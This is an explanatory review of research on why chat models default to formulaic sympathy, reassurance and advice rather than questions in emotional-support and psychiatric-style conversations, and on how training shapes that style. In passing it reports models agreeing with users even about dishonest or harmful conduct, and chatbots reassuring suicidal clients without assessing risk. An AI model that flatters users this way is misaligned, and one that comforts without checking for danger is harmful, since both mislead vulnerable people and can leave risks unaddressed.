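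The paper's abstract goes too far in calling the repetition "invisible to standard similarity metrics", because a simple measure of shared wording, the overlap in pairs of neighbouring words, was 0.02 for people and 0.09 to 0.12 for the models. Counting word pairs would detect a model that keeps saying "I understand your feelings", but it can't show whether a model with a larger vocabulary is giving advice for the fifth time in a row.

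### Do people mind the repetition?

Zhan and colleagues could check this in 69 of the conversations, taken from *SENSE-7* (2025), a collection of English conversations with general-purpose chat models in which users rated their experience. Users tended to agree less with the statement "I would use this AI agent again" when the conversation had higher stickiness (correlation −0.287, p = 0.017).

This is weak evidence, because the team ran eight such tests, pairing two measures of repetition with four ratings, and only this one reached significance. With eight tests, a cautious threshold would be a p-value below about 0.006. The other three correlations between stickiness and users' ratings were also negative, which mildly supports the hypothesis, but they were smaller. Users who disliked a conversation for some other reason, such as bad advice, might also have pushed the model into repeating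 itself.

### Sympathy at the edges of medical advice

Forum posts about heartbreak invite sympathy, so replies to them don't show how much sympathy a model offers when someone asks a medical question. *Unlikely Storyteller* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 consultations from a Chinese medical website and had OpenAI's o3-mini answer the same patients twice, once without guidance and once with a short "narrative" prompt that asked for storytelling, empathy, personal relevance and clear explanations.

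| | Doctors | o3-mini, no guidance | o3-mini, narrative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic statements per reply | 0.09 | 0.43 | 1.99 |
| Replies linking an emotion to the patient's situation | 2.6% | 14.4% | 99.1% |
| Replies considering the patient's preferences | 15.0% | 20.6% | 54.2% |
| Analogies and short stories per reply | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3.67 |

Without guidance, o3-mini expressed no sympathy in 68.8 per cent of its replies. When it did express sympathy, it often used a formula in the opening or closing lines, with the medical advice in between. Wang and colleagues noticed this formulaic sympathy when reading the replies, but give no count. The invented reply above follows the same pattern. It starts with an apology, gives the man tips without mentioning his feelings, and ends by telling him he isn't alone.

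The narrative prompt changed both the amount of sympathy and where it appeared. Many replies now mixed it with the explanations and advice, and gave a reason for the emotion, for example by calling a patient's worry understandable given an uncertain diagnosis. This is closer to the specific empathy that Sharma and colleagues grade as strong.

But the prompt may have replaced one formula with another. If 99.1 per cent of replies link an emotion to the patient's situation, some probably mention emotions that the patient never expressed. Nearly four analogies or stories per reply also seems like a lot for a question about a rash. Wang and colleagues themselves warn that such standardised empathy can start to seem scripted.

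Another weakness of the study is that o3-mini wrote its replies from a machine-made summary of each patient's message, which may have left out signs of distress. That could have made the model seem colder than if it had read the patient's own words.

### Are newer models less formulaic?

None of the newest models has had a published test of the template or of stickiness, but two studies from 2026 come close.

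*HEART* (2026) gave people and 16 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the same 300 unfinished support conversations and asked each for the next reply. It found that models relied more heavily than people on a few of the 15 strategies it compared, chiefly reassurance, acknowledgment and encouragement. The gap between the most and least common strategy was 60 percentage points for people and 71 to 80 for the four main model families, a real but modest difference. The results pool old and new models from each family, so they can't show whether the newer ones are more varied.

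In 20 of these conversations, the person seeking support was angry, sceptical or resistant to help. Human responders more often named the tension or set a boundary, while models tended to continue with the reassurance and problem-solving they used elsewhere. Twenty conversations are too few for a firm conclusion, but psychiatrists meet many reluctant patients, and a formulaic response would be most likely to fail with them.

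The most recent evidence comes from *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), which collected about 9,000 of GPT-5.6 Luna's first replies to Reddit posts. The model had either no system prompt or one that made it a close friend or a licensed therapist. Across all three conditions, each of three soothing behaviours appeared in 80 to 93 per cent of replies: treating the person's feelings as understandable, calming them down and affirming their worth. The model therefore offered comfort about as predictably as its predecessors offered validation.

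GPT-5.6 Luna adapted to some extent. It soothed people more when they vented than when they asked for advice. It also offered other ways of seeing the situation more often under the therapist prompt, and agreed more with the person's own view under the friend prompt. Chi and colleagues didn't record the order of these behaviours or count questions, so the model could be following the old template or a quite different one.

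Companies have since worked on the wording. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (March 2026) promised smoother conversations with less "overly declarative phrasing", and according to 9to5Mac, the update cut back on phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." TechRadar's *These 5 prompts really showed how ChatGPT 5.3 still has plenty of 'cringe'* found that the awkward caveats hadn't completely gone. But a model that replaced "Stop. Take a breath." with "Maybe go for a walk" would be just as sticky as before, because both are advice.

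## Do generic empathy and reassurance do harm if people like them?

Formulaic sympathy may not be a problem for the person who receives it. They don't see thousands of other people getting the same apology, summary and tips, and they may feel better after reading the reply. In studies, people usually rate written replies from chat models as more empathetic than those from clinicians.

### The case for the default style

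The best-known result comes from *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The team gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors volunteer answers. Three members of a panel of health professionals compared each pair of answers without knowing who had written which. The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6 per cent of evaluations. They rated 45.1 per cent of its answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6 per cent of the doctors'.

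One question came from someone who had splashed bleach into an eye and was afraid of going blind. The doctor wrote, "Sounds like you will be fine," advised flushing the eye, and gave a number for Poison Control. ChatGPT said it was sorry to hear about the accident, explained how to rinse the eye and when to seek urgent care, and ended by saying that blindness was unlikely. The panel rated ChatGPT's empathy 4.67 out of 5 and the doctor's 2.33.

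Most later comparisons had the same result. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 comparisons, including the one by Ayers and colleagues. Raters found the chat model significantly more empathetic in 13 of them. The average advantage was 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) pooled four of its ten studies and found an average advantage of 1.02 standard deviations. The reviews aren't independent, though, because six of those ten studies are also among the 15.

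The size of the advantage varies a lot. In one study included in both reviews, 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis rated ChatGPT only 1.38 points higher than neurologists on a scale from 10 to 50, and they were no more satisfied with its answers. Richter and colleagues are also inconsistent about which four studies they pooled. One passage includes a study of inflammatory bowel disease that found no difference in empathy, while another lists the study by Ayers and colleagues instead.

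Newer models seem to have kept their advantage over doctors. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, put 50 questions from the same Reddit forum to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025. Four medical practitioners gave the doctors' replies a larger share of negative ratings than the models' replies for empathy, accuracy, safety and almost everything else they assessed. GPT-5 did worse than Gemini on empathy.

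In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) looked for the features that make people rate these replies so highly. Trained students scored both answers to 65 of the original questions on 13 features, from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). The students didn't know that a chatbot had written any of the answers.

| Feature | ChatGPT | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
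| Seems hurried | 1.11 | 2.42 |
| Personalised, active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 |
| Encourages follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| Validation or concern | 1.81 | 1.19 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 |

ChatGPT offered more validation and reassurance, but its lead was larger for listening and for seeming unhurried. Even in 2022, its replies gave readers the impression that someone had taken time over their problem, which is the best argument for the default style.

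It's harder to tell which features raised the ratings. Ruben and colleagues grouped features that tended to occur together and tested which groups predicted higher empathy scores from 1,454 online participants. One group that predicted higher scores contained validation, reassurance and active listening, so the analysis can't show whether participants valued "I'm sorry to hear that" or the summary of their own problem that came with it. All the groups together explained only 22 per cent of the variation in ChatGPT's scores.

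### What a rating of one reply can't show

Raters probably favour ChatGPT's answers partly because they are longer. In the study by Ayers and colleagues, ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the doctors' 52. When the team looked only at the longest quarter of the doctors' answers, the preference for ChatGPT fell from 78.6 to 62.0 per cent. A study of plastic surgery questions, included in the review by Howcroft and colleagues, also tested brief versions of ChatGPT's replies. Raters found ChatGPT's full replies, but not its brief ones, significantly more empathetic than the clinicians' replies.

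The raters were often not patients. The people who judged the 2023 answers co-authored the paper, although *Large Language Models and Empathy* (Sorin, Brin and colleagues, 2024) describes them as patients. Raters may also recognize which answers came from an AI. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of advice about medicines in which doctors outperformed ChatGPT, two of the three evaluators identified ChatGPT's answers in all 70 cases, and the third did so in 69. If raters in other studies can do this too, their opinions of AI could affect their scores even when the researchers hide who wrote each answer.

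A more serious problem for clinical interviews is that someone writing a single reply has little reason to ask anything. Ruben and colleagues deliberately left out the 12 answers, of the original 195, that asked for more information, because such answers imply that the conversation continued. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it excluded the follow-up questions that a good interviewer would ask about a vague complaint.

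Weak evidence suggests that the advantage disappears in longer exchanges. The study of inflammatory bowel disease included some excerpts from multi-turn consultations, and Richter and colleagues report that raters found ChatGPT less empathetic than the doctors in these, and worse overall. Strangely, they still conclude in their review that no study found AI to worsen communication. The model was GPT-3.5, and they don't give the number of excerpts, so the result needs repeating with a current model.

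None of these ratings shows what the patient would have disclosed next. Chen and colleagues had hoped that empathy would lead patients to say more, but in their small trial, patients wrote more when the team removed the empathy instructions.

High ratings from patients also don't show that a reply is safe. In another study reviewed by Richter and colleagues, doctors flagged a few of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful, and patients rated the same answers highly. This isn't a reason to prefer the human experts, though, because they gave more harmful suggestions than ChatGPT did.

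### The effect of an AI label

Most rating studies hide who wrote each answer, but people who open ChatGPT know they are talking to a machine. Ruben and colleagues tested how much knowing the author matters by telling participants, truthfully or not, that a doctor or a chatbot had written the answer. Each participant read one answer as if they were the patient and rated its empathy from 1 to 5.

| Real author | Reader believes it's a doctor | Reader believes it's a chatbot |
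|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctor | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The chatbot label lowered the score by 0.35 points for ChatGPT's answers and 0.25 for the doctors'. Trust ratings fell in the same way. But the wording mattered much more than the label, since ChatGPT's answers scored about one point higher than the doctors' under either label. Similarly, in a study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), which Ruben and colleagues cite, AI replies made the people who received them feel more heard, but less so once they learned that an AI had written them.

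The exact size of the label effect is uncertain. The team recruited 2,484 people and dropped about a thousand who failed checks, including one on whether they remembered the supposed author. That left 978 people who believed they were reading a doctor and 476 who believed they were reading a chatbot. If the groups started out equal, the checks removed about a fifth of the doctor group and three fifths of the chatbot group. Those who remained may have had stronger views about AI than the average user.

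### What therapists do instead

Chat models did less well in a study that compared replies over several messages. For *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) wrote two scripts of five or six messages each. In one, a client is caught between a partner and disapproving parents. In the other, a client describes depression and social anxiety and then has suicidal thoughts. Seventeen licensed therapists typed a reply to each message. In May 2024, the team gave the same messages to seven chatbots, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and the companion app Replika.

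Two researchers then coded what each reply did. The table shows the average number of uses across both scripts. Psychoeducation means teaching the client about psychology or how therapy works.

| | Therapists | Chatbots | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 | 0.001 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 | 0.003 |
| Psychoeducation | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.02 |
| Reassurance | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.02 |
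| Affirming something positive | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.045 |
| Sympathy | 2.1 | 3.3 | 0.16 |

The therapists mostly asked questions, while the chatbots mostly gave advice. The chatbots also wrote over three times as many words, which may explain some of their extra advice and reassurance but makes their shortage of questions more striking. The team compared eight behaviours, and only the differences in questions and suggestions meet a cautious significance threshold of about 0.006. The difference in reassurance is large but less certain.

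The therapists also commented on replies from three of the chatbots. They liked much of the empathy, and one thought ChatGPT's opening sounded very similar to what a therapist would say, but they objected to the opinions and advice that followed. On the family dispute, one pointed out that the chatbot was already giving opinions about the relationship when nobody knew whether the client had met his girlfriend last week or three years ago. Others called the advice generic, and one warned that reasoning with a father might backfire in a family where nobody argues with him.

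The problem was worst when the client became suicidal. A therapist would ask whether the client had a plan, the means to carry it out and a history of attempts. Replies such as "there are many reasons to stick around" offered comfort without finding out any of this. Only three of the seven chatbots gave a specific emergency phone number.

These are old models, and the scripts limited what Scholich and colleagues could learn. The client's next message was the same whatever the reply, so the therapists' questions never got an answer and the chatbots' failure to ask had no consequences. The therapists also knew they were commenting on chatbots, which may have made them harsher. The study shows a clear difference in language, but it wasn't designed to test which style helps a client more.

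### How reassurance can fail

Reassurance tells someone that they have less to fear than they think. Researchers have studied it mainly in consultations about pain, often using a definition by Linton and colleagues, which *Developing and testing a measure of consultation-based reassurance* quotes. By this definition, a doctor's attempt to reduce a patient's worry succeeds only if the patient's behaviour, understanding or thoughts change. Saying "Don't worry" is therefore an attempt at reassurance that may leave the patient just as worried.

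A 2013 review by Pincus and colleagues separated cognitive reassurance, which explains the problem, from affective reassurance, which works through rapport and comfort. According to *Patient-centered consultations for persons with musculoskeletal conditions*, the review found evidence for four components: gathering data, building a relationship, generic reassurance and cognitive reassurance. In this framework, gathering data belongs early in the consultation. By default, a chat model often comforts the patient in its first sentence, before it has gathered any data.

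Suppose the man who sleeps badly is afraid that he is developing his father's bipolar disorder. If he mentions only his sleep, and the reply is "Poor sleep is very common and usually passes", it reassures him about something he wasn't worried about. He may also conclude that his father's illness isn't worth mentioning. Asking "What worries you most about it?" would have taken no longer than reassuring him.

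Reassurance can also comfort people without informing them. The doctor who wrote "Sounds like you will be fine" about the bleach didn't explain which symptoms would mean that something was wrong. ChatGPT explained them, so the default style can be good at cognitive reassurance when the problem is already clear, which it usually isn't in a first psychiatric interview.

The evidence that generic reassurance works is mixed. *‘No need to worry’*, a study of general practitioners, summarises earlier research in which reassuring statements had no effect on anxiety, reduced it temporarily or increased it. A plain statement or a normal test result tends not to reassure highly anxious patients, including some with unexplained symptoms. The usual advice is to explore and acknowledge their concerns.

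But *Testing a Model of Consultation-based Reassurance and Back Pain Outcomes* counts against the simple claim that generic reassurance does harm. Patients with back pain who reported more of it from their doctor felt better able to cope after the visit and had slightly less pain three months later, though they were no less disabled. Doctors may have given more reassurance to the patients most likely to recover, but the researchers doubt that this fully explains the results.

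*How are emotional distress and reassurance expressed in medical consultations*, a pilot study of people with incurable long-term conditions, cites earlier work in which responses to reassurance varied with its timing rather than its frequency. The paper links open questions, and replies that give patients space, to a fuller exploration of their concerns. It also links giving space to lower satisfaction with treatment, perhaps because it brings unmet needs into the open. If so, clinicians could get worse ratings for helping patients talk about their concerns.

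All this research concerns human doctors and mostly physical illness. None of the ten studies of chat models that Richter and colleagues reviewed followed patients over time, so they can't show whether a model's reassurance improves or damages anyone's health. Flückiger and colleagues, cited by the business news site Quartz, pooled 295 studies of therapy and found that a stronger bond between therapist and patient went with better results. That bond develops over many sessions, and a rating of one paragraph doesn't measure it.

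### Validating too early or too often

Validation tells people that their feelings make sense but, unlike reassurance, doesn't promise that things will be all right. Therapists use it to calm distress and strengthen their relationship with a patient. *I Understand How You Feel* (Pang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns that chat models may offer validation too soon, too frequently or with too little reason to think the person needs it.

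One study tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, on English and Japanese support conversations. After each turn, the model had to decide whether the next reply should validate the speaker's feelings. Its decision counted as correct if it matched what the original listener had done. The listeners validated after 36 per cent of turns. Without examples in the prompt, Llama chose 94 per cent of the turns after which the listeners had validated, but only 38 per cent of all the turns it chose were correct. It would have done almost as well by choosing every turn. The results imply that in 1,000 turns the listeners would validate about 360 times, GPT-4.1 nano about 690 times and Llama about 900 times.

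The correct answers are debatable, because validation might have been appropriate even where the listener didn't offer it, and because a classifier supplied most of the labels. Pang and colleagues therefore asked native speakers to judge 200 turns, half of which were labelled for validation. The published scores imply that the judges wanted validation after about two thirds of these turns, so the labels are somewhat strict. Llama marked about 97 per cent for validation, which is excessive by either standard. GPT-4.1 nano marked fewer than half when its prompt contained no examples, so the excess isn't universal even among small models. The paper didn't test large ones.

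Validating too early can hide a symptom. If the man says that in the spring he slept three hours a night and felt wonderful, a model might write, "It makes sense that you enjoyed having so much energy." That is kind and probably true, but it treats a possible sign of mania as an ordinary good mood and gives him no reason to mention the boat he couldn't afford.

Validation can also turn into agreement, and there is evidence that this affects people as well as their ratings. Quartz reports that Cheng and colleagues at Stanford tested 11 leading models and found that the models sided with users 49 per cent more often than people did, even when the user described something dishonest or harmful. A single agreeable answer left people surer of their own position and more reluctant to accept any blame for a quarrel.

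Those experiments concerned disputes, but the beliefs a depressed patient is certain of are often about himself. If he writes that his family would be better off without him, a good reply would acknowledge that he feels like a burden without agreeing that he is one. It would also ask whether he is thinking about suicide.

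## Why do chat models talk this way by default?

A chat model acquires most of its default style in training, before anyone asks it to play a psychiatrist. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. That model could continue a psychiatric interview in many styles, including a good clinician's. Later training narrows the range, so it's the obvious place to look for a cause, although what happens during the conversation matters too.

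### Rewarding an answer now over a question that pays off later

The later training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer shows the model many requests with good replies and adjusts its weights to make those replies more likely. Preference training follows:

1. The model writes two replies to the same message.
2. A person, or another model, chooses the better one.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each reply a score. In the usual formula, the chance that reply A beats reply B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of one point gives 73 per cent.
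4. The developer adjusts the chat model's weights so that its replies get higher scores.

A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation, does without the reward model and simply makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

Raters may prefer replies that give advice to replies that ask questions. Suppose a man writes that he has been feeling down. One reply sympathises and suggests exercise, and the other asks when the feeling began. The question might lead to much better advice three turns later, but the rater sees only the two replies, and the one with advice looks more helpful.

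In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that models respond poorly to ambiguous requests because raters judge each reply without seeing the later turns. They simulated those turns and preferred whichever reply led to the better outcome. On ambiguous factual questions, this improved answers by 5 per cent on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. It also made models 3 per cent more accurate than existing methods at deciding when to ask. Both gains are small, so either short-sighted ratings are only part of the problem or simulated turns are a poor substitute for real ones.

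Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, looked for the effect in the training process. They studied "grounding acts", the things a listener says to make sure both people understand each other. Besides follow-up questions, these include clarifications, which check what the other person meant, and acknowledgments such as "I see", which count only if they are the whole message.

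The team took 100 emotional support conversations between people and had a model write its own version of every message from the supporter, based on the human conversation up to that point. The table shows the percentage of messages that contained each act.

| Writer | Follow-up question | Acknowledgment only | Clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| GPT-3.5-instruct | 29.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
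| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.8 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 12.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 20.0 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| Mistral 7B, then preference-trained | 16.0 | 19.1 | 0.9 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind the 2023 doctor chatbot, asked follow-up questions less than half as often as the human supporters. GPT-3.5-instruct, which OpenAI trained with an older procedure, asked them about as often as people did. This suggests that training is the cause, but OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its methods to show which part of training is responsible. Shaikh and colleagues therefore ran both training stages themselves on Mistral 7B, a small open model, and repeated the test at ten points in each stage.

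Fine-tuning did not consistently change how well the timing of the model's follow-up questions, acknowledgments and clarifications matched that of human supporters. Preference training made the match worse, and longer training worsened it further (correlations of −0.70, −0.89 and −0.78, respectively).

After preference training, Mistral's follow-up questions became rarer, though the margins of error overlap, and its bare acknowledgments became more common. Shaikh and colleagues' summary, that training reduced grounding acts such as these, therefore doesn't quite fit Mistral. Preference training mainly made the models worse at timing these acts. In a separate set of Llama models, which other researchers had trained on human preferences, the acts became 7 to 12 per cent rarer on average, while agreement with people on when to use them fell by about 40 per cent.

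The team also counted questions in UltraFeedback, the machine-made preference dataset it had used for Mistral. A question appeared in 13.77 per cent of the preferred replies and 18.35 per cent of the rejected ones. If the two replies in a pair were otherwise unrelated, one with a question would beat one without roughly 42 per cent of the time. That is a mild penalty, though training applies it over many thousands of pairs. It may be fair, since someone who asks for a translation rarely wants a question back, but it does harm if the model also asks few questions in a clinical interview.

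Preference training doesn't remove the ability to ask questions, because GPT-4o asked them throughout the intake interviews that Shi and colleagues set up. It also can't explain everything in the table, because GPT-3.5-instruct asked plenty of follow-up questions but was almost as unlikely as the newer models to say only "I see".

### Early guesses that the model keeps

A model may also give advice early because it guesses at missing information. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 tasks, including programming and arithmetic, into pieces that a simulated user revealed over several turns. In one puzzle, the user asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages explain that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and the last adds that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that responds before the last message will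 probably answer three hours, but the right answer is five because eight snowballs melt every hour.

When a task arrived in pieces over several messages, the 15 models scored 39 per cent lower on average than when they had the whole task at the start. They kept 95 per cent of their score when all the pieces came in one message, so rewording the tasks wasn't the main cause. The models had only a minimal system prompt, with no warning that information would arrive in stages, so the drop reflects their default behaviour.

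The models could often still do the tasks. Laban and Hayashi ran each task ten times, and scores in the best runs fell by only 16 per cent, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. When they looked for reasons, they found that models proposed complete answers too soon, made assumptions about missing details and then relied on those assumptions. Longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, wrote replies a third longer than the other models did, and their scores fell by about as much.

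If early guesses cause the problem, spreading information over several turns should be harmless when the model has nothing to guess. That is roughly what happened in translation, where GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did just as well when they received a document two sentences at a time. GPT-5-mini also lost almost no accuracy in the MINT diagnosis test when the question came last. A psychiatric interview is more like the snowball puzzle, since learning that a man had a spell of elation in the spring changes the meaning of everything he has already said about his low mood.

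Later studies found similar drops but disagree about the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes them to a gap between what users express and what models understand, and argues that larger models alone won't close it. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems on 750 questions that each require several facts. Some lost much of their accuracy when the researchers reworded the question as a set of clues, before any conversation began. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduced a drop of at least 31 per cent, then used self-training to recover 75 to 100 per cent of the loss, which suggests that the models didn't simply lack the ability.

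Newer models still have some of this weakness. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, reports that accuracy fell by up to about 30 per cent when users changed what they wanted partway through. Its example of the largest drop is DeepSeek V3.2 writing database queries.

Most of these tasks have little to do with medicine. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) is more relevant because its conversations are based on real patients' questions. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first turn and 59.0 on the second, while GPT-4o went from 58.2 to 50.2. But the scores may have dropped because patients' later questions were harder to answer. The patients also asked the questions, so the test is weak evidence of how a model conducts an interview.

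### Training data and judges that favour full replies

Sometimes a counsellor's best response is a very short one, such as "Mm-hmm". If a client has just started to explain how he came to buy a boat, "Mm-hmm" lets him continue, while a paragraph of sympathy interrupts him. *When Less Is More* (Qi, 2026) examined how often these minimal responses occur in counselling datasets and whether current models use them.

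Qi counts both "I see" and brief statements such as "that sounds difficult", as long as they don't introduce a question or a new topic. The second kind is generic empathy, since it would suit almost any patient, but it can work well if the counsellor then stops talking.

Qi looked for minimal responses among counsellor turns of up to ten English words, or 15 Chinese or Japanese characters, after which the client continued at some length. Keyword filters removed questions, advice and greetings, and GPT-5.4-mini checked the remaining turns in context. Qi inspected samples from the human datasets and found that more than 94 per cent of the labels in each category were correct.

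| Dataset | Language | Origin | Counsellor turns | Minimal responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnnoMI | English | Videos of counselling | 4,859 | 1,005 (20.7%) |
| KokoroChat | Japanese | Trained counsellors in role-play | 237,735 | 11,302 (4.8%) |
| PsyDial-D4 | Chinese | Online counselling | 90,031 | 3,639 (4.0%) |
| SmileChat | Chinese | Language model | 309,698 | 69 (0.02%) |
| CACTUS | English | Language model | 491,304 | 3 |
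| CPsyCounD | Chinese | Language model | 24,220 | 1 |
| PsyDTCorpus | Chinese | Language model | 86,054 | 1 |

The four synthetic datasets contain 74 minimal responses in about 911,000 counsellor turns. AnnoMI's rate is probably high because people were speaking face to face, so the other two human datasets, which contain typed conversations, are a fairer comparison. Even in those, counsellors used minimal responses in about one turn in 20 to 25.

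In PsyDTCorpus, 67.4 per cent of the synthetic counsellors' turns end with a question mark, often after an expression of empathy. So when models write both sides of a counselling conversation, they can produce plenty of questions, but they hardly ever let the client keep talking.

Qi then tested models at points where a human counsellor had given a minimal response (284 in Chinese, 300 in Japanese and 299 in English). The general prompt asked only for the next counsellor response. The instructional prompt told the model to mainly use short replies, such as "Mm-hmm" or "I see", while the client was expressing emotions or describing experiences.

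Two model judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, classified each reply as minimal or not. They also scored from 0 to 5 how likely it was to interrupt the client, and rated its quality on an existing scale for counselling replies. That scale averages marks for comprehensiveness, professionalism, authenticity and safety, with a maximum of 2.25.

| Writer | Minimal responses (%) | Risk of interrupting | Quality |
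|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese** | | | |
| GPT-5.4, general prompt | 0.00 | 3.62 | 2.23 |
| GPT-5.4, instructed | 97.18 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Human counsellors | 100.00 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| **Japanese** | | | |
| GPT-5.4, general prompt | 0.00 | 2.81 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.4, instructed | 82.00 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 Swallow, general prompt | 2.67 | 2.63 | 1.40 |
| Swallow trained on KokoroChat | 82.67 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
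| Human counsellors | 100.00 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| **English** | | | |
| Llama 3, general prompt | 0.00 | 3.94 | 1.98 |
| Llama 3, instructed | 94.98 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Human counsellors | 100.00 | 0.02 | 0.68 |

The effect of training data is clearest in the Japanese results. Llama 3.1 Swallow, a small model adapted for Japanese, rarely gave a minimal response. After Qi trained it on KokoroChat, leaving out every conversation that contained a test case, it gave one 82.67 per cent of the time without special instructions. The same approach worked less well in Chinese, where a model trained on PsyDial-D4 reached 12.68 per cent. Two Chinese counselling models trained on synthetic conversations, SoulChat2.0 and MindChat, scored 0.00 and 0.35 per cent.

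Language models generated the synthetic counselling datasets, so the datasets' lack of minimal responses partly results from the default style. Any model trained on them can still pick up that style, but none of this proves that GPT-5.4 learned its habits from them.

Using models as judges could reinforce this style. The judges gave GPT-5.4's long replies in Chinese almost full marks for quality, and the human counsellors' replies about a fifth of the maximum. Across models and prompts, replies with higher quality scores also tended to have a higher risk of interrupting the client (correlation 0.89). Some of this follows from the scale, which counts comprehensiveness, because a reply as short as "I see" can't be comprehensive. The judges also scored all the candidate replies to a message together, which may have made the short ones look worse.

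If a developer used these quality scores to choose the better reply in preference training, the model would learn to avoid minimal responses. Zhan and colleagues found that rewarding quality alone can also increase repetition. But Qi doesn't show that any major developer trains its models with a scale like this one.

### Can't do it, or doesn't do it?

The same results show that GPT-5.4 can write minimal responses but doesn't by default, since an instruction took it from 0 to 97 per cent in Chinese and 82 per cent in Japanese. Inability may partly explain why some smaller models don't write them, such as Qwen3-8B, which reached only 23.59 per cent when instructed.

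It's less clear whether GPT-5.4 can identify when a short reply is appropriate. The instruction gave it phrases to use, and every test case called for a short reply, so a model that answered "I see" to everything would have scored 100 per cent. Qi concludes that strong models struggle to determine when minimal responses are appropriate. That may be true, but GPT-5.4's 0 per cent could also come from a strong habit of writing full replies, even when it can identify the right moment for a short one. To find out, researchers would need to include cases where a short reply such as "I see" would be wrong, for example when the man says that his family would be better off without him.

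An earlier experiment by Shaikh and colleagues did test timing. They told GPT-3.5-turbo to ask clarifying questions when necessary, continue the conversation with follow-up questions and show empathy through acknowledgment. Its rate of follow-up questions rose from 10.8 to 42.3 per cent, well above the human rate of 27.9, so the model could already ask them in 2023.

They call the remaining disagreement with people a fundamental problem that prompting alone can't easily solve. This seems too pessimistic for follow-up questions. The model's agreement with the human supporters about when to ask one rose from 0.12 to 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and agreement between two people was only 0.36. But the model's timing of clarifications was slightly worse than chance even with the instruction.

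### Copying its own earlier turns

A model may also pick up habits from its own earlier turns, as Chen and colleagues suspected of their chatbot's repeated "Okay, I understand".

The best evidence that earlier turns can affect later ones this way comes from Laban and Hayashi. In one condition, they revealed a task piece by piece and then repeated all the pieces in a final message. Even then, GPT-4o averaged 76.6 out of 100, compared with 90.9 when it received the same pieces in a single opening message. They also found that models rely too heavily on their own earlier wrong answers.

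However, repeating a phrase is different from keeping a wrong answer. A direct test would be to replace the model's stock phrases in the transcript with varied ones and see whether its next reply changed. If the reply didn't change, the model would probably be repeating itself because it has the same tendencies at every turn.

A model has this style from the start, before it has any turns of its own to copy. Shaikh and colleagues and Qi both had models continue conversations in which people had written all the earlier turns. GPT-5.4 therefore had only a human counsellor to imitate, but it still gave no minimal responses under the general prompt. Copying its own turns may still help a model keep the style going over a long interview.

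### What developers say they want

Developers also publicly describe how their models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful".

OpenAI changed its approach in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* puts more weight on good judgment in situations that a model's instructions don't explicitly address. A system prompt that only says "act as a psychiatrist" creates many such situations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style rules, and style should now depend more on what users prefer. Those preferences may not lead to better interviews, since people rate the default style highly.

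Some of the new guidance would encourage questions. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and reports that models should now seek clarification as needed and check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection. OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which is close to the fault Zhang and colleagues suspect in preference labels.

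Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI cut back its passages on kindness, loving humanity and being curious, and argues that these were more than matters of style. An interviewer needs curiosity, for example. Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's Claude Constitution, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue.

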